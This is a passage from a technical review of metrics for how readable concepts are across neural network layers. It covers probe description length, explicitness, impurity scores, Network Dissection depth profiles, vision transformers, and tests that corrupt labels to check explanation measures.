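Even a simple probe can be accurate without detecting the concept, because it can use things that usually appear alongside the concept. *Probing the Probes* tests this on a late layer of ResNet-50, using 148 objects from Broden. For each object, the researchers trained a linear probe on 50 images that contained it and 50 that didn't. They then ran the probe on more images without the object until it had wrongly flagged 50 of them. Finally, they trained a second probe to tell these false positives from the original 50 images without the object.

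The second probe was trained without any images labelled with the object, yet it classified 74% of test images correctly on average. The ordinary probe classified 81% correctly, and guessing would give 50%. The two probes' directions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet".

The researchers conclude that ordinary probes rely heavily on spurious correlations. A horse probe, for example, might respond to fields and fences. The experiment is good evidence that a probe can be highly accurate without being trained on any examples of the concept, but it can't measure how much ordinary probes rely on these correlations. The ordinary probes separated their training images perfectly for all 148 objects. Each one therefore already solves the second probe's training task, because it gives positive scores to all the false positives and negative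 scores to all the training images without the object. We would expect the second probe to learn a similar direction, whatever that direction represents. Some of the "false" positives may also contain the object but lack a label for it.

A more direct test is to check which part of the image the probe's evidence comes from. *Probing the Probes* proposes three kinds of alignment measure: accuracy on hard examples, segmentation scores that compare the probe's evidence with the object's mask, and robustness to changes in the image. Probes that didn't depend on the object's position, or whose training took its location into account, were generally better aligned. The segmentation scores require pixel annotations, so using them removes one of the main practical advantages of probing, which is that whole-image labels are enough.

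### Counting the labels a probe needs

Accuracy is measured once, at the end of training. Two layers can reach the same accuracy even if one needs far more labels, and the area under a probe's curve can capture this difference.

Suppose a concept is present in half of 1,000 examples. We train a probe on the first 10 labels, then on the first 100, then on all 1,000, and measure its loss on new examples each time. The loss is the average number of bits per label needed to correct the probe's predictions, so guessing gives a loss of 1 bit.

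| Labels used for training | Loss, layer A | Loss, layer B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With all the labels, both probes are 97% accurate. Now imagine sending the labels to someone who has the activations but not the labels. The first 10 cost 1 bit each. Both sides then train the same probe on those 10 and use it to compress the next 90, and they retrain on all 100 to compress the last 900. The totals are

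layer A: 10 + 90 × 0.5 + 900 × 0.2 = 235 bits,
layer B: 10 + 90 × 0.9 + 900 × 0.6 = 631 bits.

This is the online version of description length that Voita and Titov use. In general, for labels with K possible values and blocks that end at t₁, t₂ and so on,

description length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1, given their activations),

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. As the blocks get smaller, the total approaches the area under the curve of loss against the number of labels. It penalises a layer both for a high final loss and for learning slowly.

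They repeated the control-task experiment on ELMo using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The table gives accuracy in percent and description length in thousands of bits. Layer 0 is the word embeddings.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
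| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags took 1.75 times as many bits to encode. Description length was also more stable. Changing the random seed could reverse the ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy, but not by description length.

Description length ranks layer 1 ahead of layer 2, the reverse of the order selectivity gives. Dividing the description length for random tags by the length for real ones gives 5.4 for layer 1 and 6.2 for layer 2, which puts layer 2 ahead again. The ranking therefore depends on whether a layer should lose credit for making individual words easy to recognise, and no choice of probe can settle that.

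Voita and Titov also calculate a variational version, which charges for the probe itself:

KL(β ‖ α) − E[ Σ log₂ p(label, given its activations) ].

Here α is a distribution over the probe's weights that both sides agree on in advance, β is the distribution after training, and E is the average over β. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training moved the weights. This version penalises complicated probes instead of slow learning and has no horizontal axis, but it ranked the layers the same way. It also removes unnecessary units during training. At layer 0, the probe's two hidden layers shrank to 33 and 49 units for the real tags, but only to 214 and 137 for the random ones.

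### Subtracting the loss that never goes away

Description length keeps growing with the number of labels as long as the final loss is above zero, and this growth can hide the difference between layers. If the example above had 100,000 labels instead of 1,000, each layer would need another 99,000 × 0.2 = 19,800 bits. The totals would be 20,035 and 20,431, which differ by only 2%.

Whitney and colleagues avoid this with surplus description length, which counts only the loss above a target ε:

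surplus = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε), summed over i = 1, 2, 3, …,

where L(i) is the expected loss of a probe trained on i labels. With ε = 0.2 and the same blocks as before, layer A has a surplus of 35 bits and layer B has 431, however many labels follow. They also propose a simpler measure, the number of labels the probe needs to reach ε. That is 100 for layer A and 1,000 for layer B.

They tested these measures on parts of speech in ELMo. The word embeddings had the shortest description length of the three layers with 461 labels but the longest with 474,838. The two contextual layers had almost the same final loss but clearly different surpluses. The lengths are in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits), with ε = 0.1.

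| ELMo layer | Final loss | Labels needed to reach ε | Description length | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 237,967 | 52,649 | 2,765 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 474,838 | 65,469 | 7,070 |

The last two columns are inconsistent. By definition, the surplus is at least the description length minus ε times the number of labels, so it should be at least 5,165 for layer 1 and 17,985 for layer 2. The published figures are well below that. The two columns may use different approximations of the curve between the dataset sizes that the researchers tested. Layer 1 scores better either way, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The choice of ε also matters, because the probe on layer 2 reached that target only with the full dataset. With a slightly stricter target, the experiment would have given only a lower bound on layer 2's surplus.

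*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* subtracts the trained probe's test loss, which removes the need to choose ε. In the example, this also gives 35 and 431 bits. But if a layer contains nothing about the concept and the probe's loss stays at 1 bit throughout, the excess is 0, the best possible score. When comparing layers, a small excess therefore indicates that the concept is easy to read only if the final loss is also low.

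### Counting the capacity a probe needs

Explicitness, the score that Eastwood and colleagues propose, varies the capacity of the probe instead of the number of labels. Let κ₁ to κ_T be increasing capacities, such as tree depths or numbers of weights, and plot the loss of the best probe at each one. If S is the area between this curve and its own lowest point, up to the capacity where it gets there, then

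explicitness = 1 − S / [ ½ (κ_T − κ₁)(ℓ_b − ℓ*) ],

where ℓ_b is the loss of a baseline that ignores the activations and ℓ* is the best possible loss. Suppose probes with capacities 1, 2 and 3 have losses of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, the baseline loss is 1 and the best possible is 0. The area is then 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, the denominator is 1, and explicitness is 0.5.

Explicitness is lower when only a larger probe can reach some of the information, but missing information doesn't lower it. A layer with no information about the concept scores 1, because larger probes do no better on it than the smallest one. Eastwood and colleagues therefore report explicitness together with informativeness, which is 1 minus the lowest loss.

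The type of probe also matters. One of their tests used photos of a robot arm with seven known properties, such as the colour and shape of the object it held. When they mixed the seven labels linearly, neural network probes gave the mixture an explicitness of 1.0, because even the smallest probe, which was linear, could undo the mixing. Random forests gave it 0.72, because a decision tree splits on one number at a time and needs many splits to follow a diagonal boundary. In this respect, a shallow tree is closer to AUiC than to a linear probe.

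Width is a bigger problem for comparing layers, because explicitness, unlike AUiC, tends to favour wide ones. On the same photos, an autoencoder with 10 channels had an explicitness of 0.72, and one with 500 channels had 0.93. Even a linear probe has more weights on a wider layer, so probes of "the same" capacity aren't equally powerful on layers of different widths. With neural network probes, the raw pixels scored 0.82, as high as the features of a trained ResNet18.

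The main evidence that explicitness is useful is its correlation of 0.96 with how well linear probes did on 14 further tasks, across 30 autoencoder representations. But the tasks were weighted sums and thresholds of the same seven labelled properties, so a representation from which the properties were easy to read linearly was almost bound to make the tasks easy too. A high correlation on tasks less directly related to those properties would be more convincing.

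### Looking for a concept outside its own channels

Description length and explicitness do not measure which channels a probe uses. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, check whether information about a concept appears in channels other than the ones meant for it. They designed their niche impurity score for bottlenecks, where each concept is supposed to have its own channel.

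For each concept i and threshold β, they define a niche, which contains every channel whose correlation with the concept's label is above β (ignoring the sign). A small neural network then tries to predict the concept from the channels outside the niche. Write NIᵢ(β) for its AUROC. With k concepts, the score is

NIS = ∫ (1/k) Σ NIᵢ(β) dβ, for β from 0 to 1.

The horizontal axis is the correlation threshold, and a smaller area is better. A score of 0.5 means that the concepts can't be read from the channels outside the niches, and a score near 1 means that each concept can be read from many channels that seem unrelated to it.

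In the layer that mixed eight concepts in eight channels, every channel has a correlation of about 0.35 with every concept. When β is below 0.35, all the channels are in the niche, so the probe has no channels left to use and its AUROC is 0.5. When β is higher, the niche is empty, so the probe can use the whole layer and its AUROC is 1. The niche impurity is therefore 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 1 = 0.82. The same layer has an AUiC of 0, although a linear probe reads its concepts perfectly. A layer with a perfect 0-or-1 detector for each concept would have a niche impurity of 0.5.

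However, the score can also be high when no information is in the wrong place. Suppose each channel ranks every example of its own concept above all the others and reveals nothing about other concepts, but its values vary enough that its correlation with the label is only 0.8. Once β passes 0.8, the channel is no longer in its own niche, and the probe can read the concept from it perfectly. The score is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 instead of 0.5.

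*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) reports a more serious problem. In the pairs of models it examined, niche impurity fell as leakage rose, so the leakier models looked purer. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* still used the score in 2026.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues have a second score for information within a single channel. They train a probe to predict each concept j from each channel i, put the AUROCs in a k × k matrix, and do the same with the true labels in place of the channels. The oracle impurity score is the size of the difference between the two matrices:

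OIS = (2/k) ‖π(channels) − π(labels)‖,

where π is the matrix of AUROCs and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Comparing with the true labels is a sensible precaution. If birds with black wings usually have black tails, a perfect "black wing" channel will predict black tails too, and the score doesn't count this as an impurity.

Neither score measures which part of the input a channel responds to. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) trained models of different depths on images of two objects, then changed parts of the image that should have been irrelevant to a concept. Concept predictions depended on those parts much more in some models than in others, but all the models appeared clean on both impurity scores.

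## How readability changes with depth and architecture

Researchers can apply any of these readouts to every layer of a network and plot the scores against depth. The shape of the curve depends on the network, the readout and the kind of concept. Scores for colours and objects, for instance, tend to peak at opposite ends of the network.

### Colours first, objects later

The best-known profile is of an AlexNet that recognises scenes. Zhou and colleagues took short descriptions that people had written for each channel after seeing the image patches that activate it most, and asked other people whether the descriptions were valid. The table shows the number of channels with a valid description in each of the five convolutional layers, by kind of concept.

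| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all channels | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| with a valid description | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |

Colours and textures account for 55 of the 57 describable channels in conv1 but only 35 of the 194 in conv5. Objects are the largest group by conv3, so most of the change happens in the first half of the network.

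Bau and colleagues saw the same progression when they used Network Dissection to choose the labels from Broden, both in this network and in an AlexNet trained to recognise objects in ImageNet. Zhou and colleagues also found more object and scene detectors in the higher layers of VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet.

The order is convincing, but the number of unique detectors probably exaggerates how much more readable the late layers are. Broden has more than a thousand objects, parts and scenes, but only 11 colours, 47 textures and 32 materials. A layer that detects only colours, textures and materials can therefore have at most 90 unique detectors, however good its channels are.

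Broden's labels also fit the early layers less well. Among the channels that people could describe, raters accepted 37% of Network Dissection's labels in conv1 and 71% in conv5. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that Broden's colours and textures describe only a minority of conv1 channels well.

### Ranking the convolutional networks

Comparisons between networks mostly use the last convolutional layer, where Network Dissection finds the most detectors. Bau and colleagues ranked ResNet-152 first by number of unique detectors in that layer, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Zhou and colleagues added DenseNet-161, which came second. Both papers show these counts in charts, without exact figures. Both suggest that deeper architectures are more interpretable.

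These networks also differ in width. The layer in question has 256 channels in AlexNet, 512 in VGG-16 and 2,048 in ResNet-152. When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of unique detectors by the number of channels, VGG came first. That ratio penalises wide layers. Broden has 1,197 concepts, so ResNet-152 can't score above 58% even if it detects all of them. Zhou and colleagues prefer the plain count as a measure of diversity, but warn that it may favour large networks.

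Some of ResNet's lead may be due to width, since the widened AlexNet had many more unique detectors than the standard one. Zhou and colleagues also tripled the width of AlexNet's earlier layers (except the first), which increased the number of unique detectors throughout the network. But the gains levelled off well before AlexNet's last layer was as wide as ResNet-152's, so width seems to help only up to a point.

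These networks all date from 2012 to 2016, and the trend didn't hold for every later network. Godfrey and colleagues found far fewer interpretable channels in ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, than in a standard ResNet-50.

### What training changes

Networks trained on Places, a collection of scene photos, had more unique detectors than those trained on ImageNet. Bau and colleagues point out that a scene contains many objects, so a scene classifier may benefit from detecting them. But Broden probably also favours scene classifiers, because all of its scene labels and many of its object labels come from ADE, a collection of scenes. ImageNet has more than 100 breeds of dog, so a network trained on it could have 20 channels for 20 breeds that count as only one unique detector, "dog".

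Zhou and colleagues also examined 12 self-supervised networks, which learn from tasks that need no human labels, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photos. All but one used AlexNet or a close variant. The networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. The one that learned to colourise grey photos had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its inputs had no colour.

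Bau and colleagues retrained the scene-recognising AlexNet several times to test the effect of training methods, including dropout and batch normalisation. Dropout switches off random channels during training, and batch normalisation rescales each channel to a standard mean and spread.

| Version | Accuracy | Detectors in conv5 |
|---|---|---|
| standard, three different random starts | about 50.0% | similar number each time |
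| without dropout | 49.2% | more textures, fewer objects |
| with batch normalisation | 50.5% | significantly fewer |

The version of AlexNet with batch normalisation was the most accurate but the least interpretable. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate the layer's axes. But rescaling channels one at a time doesn't mix them, so it isn't clear why it would. ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 also use batch normalisation throughout and had the highest numbers of unique detectors, so the AlexNet result may not apply to other architectures.

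Detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 of 300,000 training steps. Many of them remain when the network is retrained for a new task. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet AlexNet on Places, 139 of the 256 channels in conv5 kept detecting the same concept. Of the 117 that changed, 109 switched to a concept with a similar shape, texture, colour or type of object. One channel switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls.

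### Similar concepts at similar depths?

Network Dissection can't show whether two networks detect the same concept at corresponding points. *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues, 2023) compared YOLOv5, SSD and Faster R-CNN, three networks that find objects in photos. All three were trained on the same dataset, but each has a different backbone, the convolutional network that processes the images.

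For each concept and layer, the researchers trained a linear probe and computed the cosine similarity between its direction and the layer's activations for each of 200 photos. If two layers represent a concept similarly, photos with high values in one should have high values in the other. The researchers therefore measured the similarity of two layers as the correlation between their 200 values, averaged over the concepts.

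Mikriukov and colleagues compared SSD with YOLOv5 and found that layers at the same relative depth, such as halfway through each network, tended to be the most similar. Faster R-CNN was an exception. Its backbone, MobileNetV3, seemed to represent the same concepts in two separate regions, at the beginning and in the middle. The researchers attribute this to how its blocks pass information forward.

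The evidence is fairly narrow, since all seven concepts were parts of people, such as "legs" and "hair". The probes learned them from image patches that the researchers had extracted with YOLOv5 itself. The correlation measures agreement between the layers, so two layers could score highly while both represent a concept badly.

A second experiment shows that whether matching layers sit at similar relative depths depends on how depth is defined. The researchers extracted five recurring activation patterns per layer from photos of faces, without using labels, and compared where the patterns appeared in the images. They found one layer in each network whose patterns matched those in the other networks one to one. In their list of 11 layers per network, from early to late, the matching layer is fourth for YOLOv5, between the sixth and seventh for SSD, and tenth for Faster R-CNN. But the list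 for YOLOv5 continues well past its backbone. Within the backbone, the matching layer is the eighth of ten modules, much closer to Faster R-CNN's position.

### Vision transformers

An early convolutional layer responds to a small patch of the image at a time, so it can hardly detect a whole dog. Vision transformers don't have this limit, because attention connects every part of the image from the first block. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) asked in *From Colors to Classes* whether vision transformers still start with simple concepts.

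They labelled neurons with CLIP-Dissect. CLIP first scores how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each of 113,305 images. Each neuron then gets the word that best fits the images that activate it most, with a penalty for words that fit many images. The four models had the same architecture, with 12 blocks and 768 labelled neurons in each, but differed in training:

- a supervised ViT, which learned from labelled images;
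- DINOv2, which learned from 142 million unlabelled images;
- MAE, which learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images;
- CLIP's own image model, which learned to match images with captions.

In all four models, the concepts in the first layers were mainly colours. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, while objects, animals and plants dominated the late ones. A ResNet-50 showed the same general order. The number of different words per layer rose from under 100 in the early layers to about twice as many in the late ones. DINOv2's count fell slightly at first, then rose sharply in its last layer.

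These results also update the older finding about self-supervision. Almost half of the labelled neurons in MAE's middle layers were still texture neurons. But DINOv2, which is also self-supervised, had a very high share of neurons for animals and plants in its late layers.

Dorszewski and colleagues kept only the neurons whose match with their word was better than the layer's average, which left about 310 to 330 per layer whatever the layer's quality. The rising number of words therefore doesn't mean that more neurons become readable. They chose this cut-off to make the layers comparable, and they acknowledge that it hides differences in how interpretable the layers are. With a fixed cut-off, DINOv2 would have had more concepts than the other models.

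The variety of words therefore rises while the number of neurons stays nearly constant. In the supervised model's first layer, 19 neurons had the label "green". The method's vocabulary probably contributes too, since only 45 of the 1,450 words it used were colours, while 449 were objects or machines. Two neurons for slightly different greens will often share a word, unlike neurons for violins and telescopes.

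The choice of neurons is also open to question. Dorszewski and colleagues labelled the outputs of each MLP block, which go straight into the residual stream, so there is no clear reason for concepts to align with individual neurons. Comparing these neurons with random rotations of the same outputs would help test whether they do. The trend may also depend on which features are read from each layer. Chiaburu and colleagues' autoencoder features for DINO, an earlier model, did not become steadily easier to describe with depth.

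### What the last layers discard

When Dorszewski and colleagues retrained three of the transformers to recognise bird species or blood cells, the late layers had fewer different concepts than before. For example, labels for human activities became rarer in the blood-cell models. This is what we would expect if networks drop concepts their task doesn't need.

A network can drop a concept by cancelling it out. Suppose channel A outputs "wheel" + "red", where each concept is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and channel B outputs "red". Both concepts are perfectly readable from this layer. If the next layer computes only A − B, only "wheel" is left. Differences between photos of the same class don't help a classifier choose the right class, so training favours weights that cancel them.

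Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, measured this in a simulation where they knew the cause of every difference between images. They generated small pictures of coloured shapes with 16 independent properties. Three of the properties helped to predict a yes-or-no outcome, and the other 13 were visible but irrelevant. They trained 90 small convolutional networks to predict the outcome, and defined the importance of a property z in a layer with outputs H as

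importance = Var(E[H | z]) / Var(H),

which is the share of the layer's variance that comes from changing z, averaged over everything else. The table gives the combined share of the irrelevant properties, as a percentage of the importance of all 16. The ranges cover six versions of the simulation, which differed in how strongly each relevant property affected the outcome.

| Layer | Share of the 13 irrelevant properties |
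|---|---|
| two before the last | 72–84% |
| one before the last | 32–46% |
| last (the prediction) | 1–2% |

If a layer gave all 16 properties equal weight, the 13 irrelevant ones would have 81% of the total. Two layers before the end, the networks therefore still gave the useful properties hardly any extra weight, and nearly all of the filtering happened in the last two steps. The final drop is not very surprising, because the last layer outputs a single number, and the network would make poor predictions if the irrelevant properties affected that number much.

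A concept can be easy to read even if it accounts for a small share of the variance. For example, a layer might have 99 identical channels for "melanoma" and one for "ruler", each with the same variance. If the two concepts are independent, "ruler" accounts for 1% of the variance, yet a probe can read it perfectly. AUiC would be 1 if every channel were a perfect detector.

### Estimating the shares in real networks

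With real photos, nobody knows what caused each difference, so Rane and colleagues developed ICON to estimate the shares from labelled examples. It looks for a weighted combination of concepts and a weighted combination of channels that vary together as strongly as possible. It then removes what the pair explains and looks for another. Where correlated concepts could explain the same variance, ICON gives the credit to the one with the largest weight. Whatever the concepts can't explain stays as a separate share, so the total is always 1:

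Σ importance of each concept + unexplained share = 1.

In the simulation, ICON misplaced 34% of the importance two layers before the last and 22% one layer before it, compared with 52% and 39% for the best of seven other methods. At the last layer, ICON was slightly worse than the best alternative, misplacing 15% against 14%.

Rane and colleagues then trained VGG-16 networks to classify skin conditions. For one network, they added a dark ring, like the view through a microscope, to 40% of the melanoma photos. They trained another without rings. When both networks were later given photos with rings, ICON detected the ring in the early layers of both. In the network trained without rings, the ring faded four layers before the output. In the network trained with them, it kept a large share up to the prediction, which suggests that this network learned to use the ring as a shortcut.

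Linear probes showed a much smaller difference between the two networks. As the researchers made rings more common in the melanoma test photos, the probe's score for "ring" in the untouched network rose to as much as 12% of the total for all concepts, while ICON's stayed below 1%.

Rane and colleagues count the probe's result as a false positive because a network can't have learned to rely on something absent from its training data. But it can't have learned to ignore it either, so an unfamiliar dark ring could still affect its activations. When nearly all the photos with rings show melanomas, ICON's rule for shared credit can also lower the score for rings by giving "melanoma" the credit for both. ICON's score was just as low when the correlation was only 0.30, though, which is better evidence for the method.

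The labels left about 80% or more unexplained at every hidden layer of these networks, and the comparison above divides up only the remainder. The unexplained share fell to 55% at the output of the untouched network and 42% at the output of the one with the shortcut.

### Language models often do best in the middle

A language model's last layer has to predict the next word, which may require little of the information about the whole text that an earlier layer contains. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer's activations as summaries of texts on 32 tasks, including classification and clustering. They compared Pythia, a transformer that predicts the next word; BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words; and Mamba, which predicts the next word without attention.

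In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. This alone is weak evidence that intermediate layers are better, because the last of 24 layers would come first in only about 4% of tasks even if all were equally good. The improvement averaged between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often around the middle, which is stronger evidence. These tasks measure how useful a layer is for grouping and comparing texts, so the results don't show where any particular concept is most readable.

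Skean and colleagues link the pattern to compression, which they measure by taking the activations at every word of a text and calculating how their variation is spread over directions. If pᵢ is the share along direction i, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. It is 0 if all the activations lie along one direction and log 8, or 2.08, if they spread evenly over eight. In Pythia, the entropy drops sharply in the middle layers. It stays high in BERT, and it changes less with depth in Mamba than in Pythia.

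Results from image models seem to support the idea that next-item prediction causes the drop in probe accuracy in later layers. Skean and colleagues trained probes to recognise ImageNet classes from each layer of five vision transformers. Accuracy rose through to the last layers in ViT, DINOv2, MAE and BEiT. In AIM, which predicts an image patch by patch, accuracy peaked in the middle layers, and the model also showed the drop in entropy.

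AIM is only one example, and BERT doesn't fit the explanation well. BERT doesn't predict the next word and has no strong drop in entropy, but its intermediate layers still beat its last one. MAE and BEiT learn by filling in gaps, as BERT does, but they improve up to the last layer. A simpler explanation may be that the last layers specialise in whatever the model has to output. That would also fit the supervised ViT, whose training task, recognising labelled images, was much like the test.

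### Concepts with several peaks

To follow one concept through a language model, a researcher can collect texts with and without it and measure how far apart the two groups are at each layer. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, defines the separation at layer l as

S(l) = ‖mean of A − mean of B‖ / √( ½ (tr Σ_A + tr Σ_B) ),

where A and B are the two groups' activations and tr Σ is a group's total variance, summed over all channels. S is the distance between the groups' centres relative to their spread, and it requires no probe. For example, if the centres are 3 apart and each group has a total variance of 9, S is 1.

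Unlike a probe, S also depends on channels unrelated to the concept. Adding 100 channels of noise with a variance of 0.25 each raises the total variance from 9 to 34. S falls to 3/√34, or 0.51, although a probe that ignores the new channels could separate the groups as well as before. Henry acknowledges that two layers with the same S can differ in how separable the groups are.

Henry calculated these curves for 35 language models from eight families and seven concepts: credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence. Many curves had more than one peak. In Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers, sentiment peaked only at layer 10, but temporal order peaked at layers 4 and 12. Looking only for the best layer would miss the earlier peak.

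Henry divides each curve at the low points between peaks and calls each piece a concept allocation zone. Each pairing of a concept with a model had 2.20 zones on average. This method puts every layer in a zone, so being in a zone is no evidence that a layer does anything special for the concept. In GPT-2-XL, for example, the single zone for causation covers all 48 layers.

The number of zones also depends on how small a bump counts as a peak. Henry's settings count a bump as a peak if it rises by at least 0.5% of the curve's maximum, then merge neighbouring peaks if the dip between them is shallower than 3% of that maximum. These thresholds are lenient for noisy data. With 250 independent texts per group, as in Henry's plotted examples, two groups with no real difference would still have an S of about √(2/250), or 0.09, because their averages differ by chance. Shuffling the texts between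 the groups would give a chance baseline for the whole curve.

Separation sometimes peaks in the first block or two, especially for credibility. Henry suspects that these early peaks come from telltale words, although a comparison with the word embeddings didn't confirm it. That explanation would fit the earlier result for "ambition", which a probe could usually recognise from word choice alone.

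Peaks in S don't show whether the concept keeps the same direction. *Geometric Evolution Maps*, a companion paper, notes that separation can peak while the direction is still rotating. A probe trained at one peak may therefore fail at the next.

The study's main strength is its breadth, and the larger peaks are probably real. But the 35 models are not independent, because six are versions further trained to follow instructions, and related models often share training data. The August 2026 version also retracts some claims from the May original. The safest reading is that the study is good evidence that one "best layer" can be misleading, and that the average of 2.20 is a product of the settings.

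### Comparing layers fairly

Width is the easiest difference to correct. When ecologists compare the number of species in samples of different sizes, they first cut the larger sample down to the size of the smaller one. The same method works for layers. Suppose one layer has 256 channels and detects 60 concepts, while another has 512 channels and detects 100, with one channel for each concept. A random half of the wider layer would detect 50 on average, so the narrower layer detects more concepts at equal width. Averaging over many random halves would make the comparison reliable.

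Differences in map resolution are harder to correct. Convolutional networks usually shrink their activation maps with depth, which puts small concepts at a disadvantage in late layers. In a 224-pixel photo, each cell of a 14 × 14 map covers 16 × 16 pixels, so a channel could mark an eye of that size exactly. Each cell of a 7 × 7 map covers 32 × 32 pixels, so a one-cell mask would have an IoU of only 0.25 with the same eye. Interpolation can shrink the mask, but it can't restore the lost detail. Mikriukov and colleagues list low and differing resolution among the limits of their own mask comparison. The vision transformers above avoid both problems because all their layers have the same width and grid.

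Relative depth lets us plot a 12-layer and a 48-layer network on the same axis, but comparing them this way assumes that the deeper network goes through the same stages over more layers. It might instead repeat one stage many times. Where counting starts also matters, especially in shallow networks. In a 12-block model, counting the input embedding as a layer shifts relative depths by about eight percentage points.

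Averages over depth are risky when a curve has several peaks. Here are made-up probe accuracies for two five-layer networks:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Mean | Centre of mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Network B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 3 |

Networks A and B have the same mean score and the same centre of mass, so both seem to represent the concept around layer 3. Layer 3 is the best layer in network B, but in network A it is no better than the first or last layer. Publishing the whole curve of scores across layers, with error bars, would prevent this mistake.

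## Whether the scores track human understanding and what the network uses

A metric can rank layers consistently and still measure the wrong thing. To check, we can deliberately corrupt the labels and see whether the score falls, ask people whether they understand the high-scoring channels, or test whether the network's output depends on the concepts.

### Spoiling the labels

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that almost every score for a labelled channel compares two lists. One holds the channel's activation on each input (or each pixel or word), and the other records whether the concept is present there. The scores differ mainly in the formula they use to compare them.

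To show why the formula matters, they imagine a channel that fires only on pets. Given images of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, it fires on the dogs and the cat.

| Proposed label | Share of active images that show the concept | Share of concept images where the channel is on | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

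The first measure doesn't distinguish the correct label, "pet", from "animal", which is too general, and the second doesn't distinguish it from "dog", which is too specific. Only IoU distinguishes "pet" from both.

Two tests turn this into a general check. The missing labels test deletes each positive label with a probability of one half. The extra labels test adds positive labels at random until there are about twice as many. If the original concept was right for the channel, both changes should lower the score. Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on vision and language models, and on simulated channels that match their concept perfectly. A measure passes if the score falls by more than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for over 90% of channels in every case. Here are some of the results for real networks:

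| Measure | Score fell with labels missing | Score fell with extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| area under the precision–recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
| AUROC, as INVERT uses it | 52.8% | 100.0% | no |
| accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| share of active inputs that show the concept | 98.7% | 0% | no |
| share of concept inputs where the channel is on | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |

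The comparison includes two versions of AUROC. The one INVERT uses ranks inputs by activation and treats the label as the truth. It fails the missing labels test, which fits INVERT's tendency to choose one narrow class. The other version treats the channel as the truth and the label as the prediction. It fails the extra labels test, so neither version is safe to use by itself.

### Why rare concepts cause trouble

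Take a channel that is on for a share γ of inputs, exactly those that show its concept. Its AUROC is 1. Now delete half the labels. A share γ/2 of the inputs still activate the channel but count as negatives, out of 1 − γ/2 negatives in total. Each of them ties with every remaining positive, and a tie costs half a point, so AUROC falls by

½ × (γ/2) / (1 − γ/2) = γ / (4 − 2γ).

The drop is 0.17 for a concept present in half of all inputs. For a concept present in one input in a thousand, it is 0.00025, which is too small to detect in practice, because the real negatives far outnumber the wrongly labelled inputs. The worst-case error for an ImageNet class of that frequency was 0.19, several hundred times as large.

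Accuracy has the same weakness, since it falls by only γ/2. IoU does not, because it excludes inputs where the channel is off and the concept is absent. With half the labels removed, the channel and the concept overlap on γ/2 of the inputs and together cover γ, so IoU falls from 1 to 0.5 however rare the concept is.

Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing both tests doesn't make a measure good. They also checked how well each measure separates right labels from wrong ones on neurons with a known function, mostly output neurons. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88, IoU 0.81 and INVERT's AUROC 0.76. Correlation probably does better than IoU because it uses the strength of each activation and needs no threshold θ. But layer scores are meant for hidden channels, which may behave differently from output neurons.

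### Would balanced IoU pass?

Balanced IoU was not among the 18 measures, but we can work out the answer for a perfect channel. Deleting half the labels lowers its score by

¼ + γ / (4 − 2γ),

and doubling them lowers it by ¼ + γ / (2 − 2γ). Both drops are at least 0.25, which is half of the range that AUiC uses. Balanced IoU therefore passes for perfect channels at any concept frequency.

Weak matches are different. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pixels, a concept covers 1,000 of them, and a channel is on at 150 pixels, all inside the concept.

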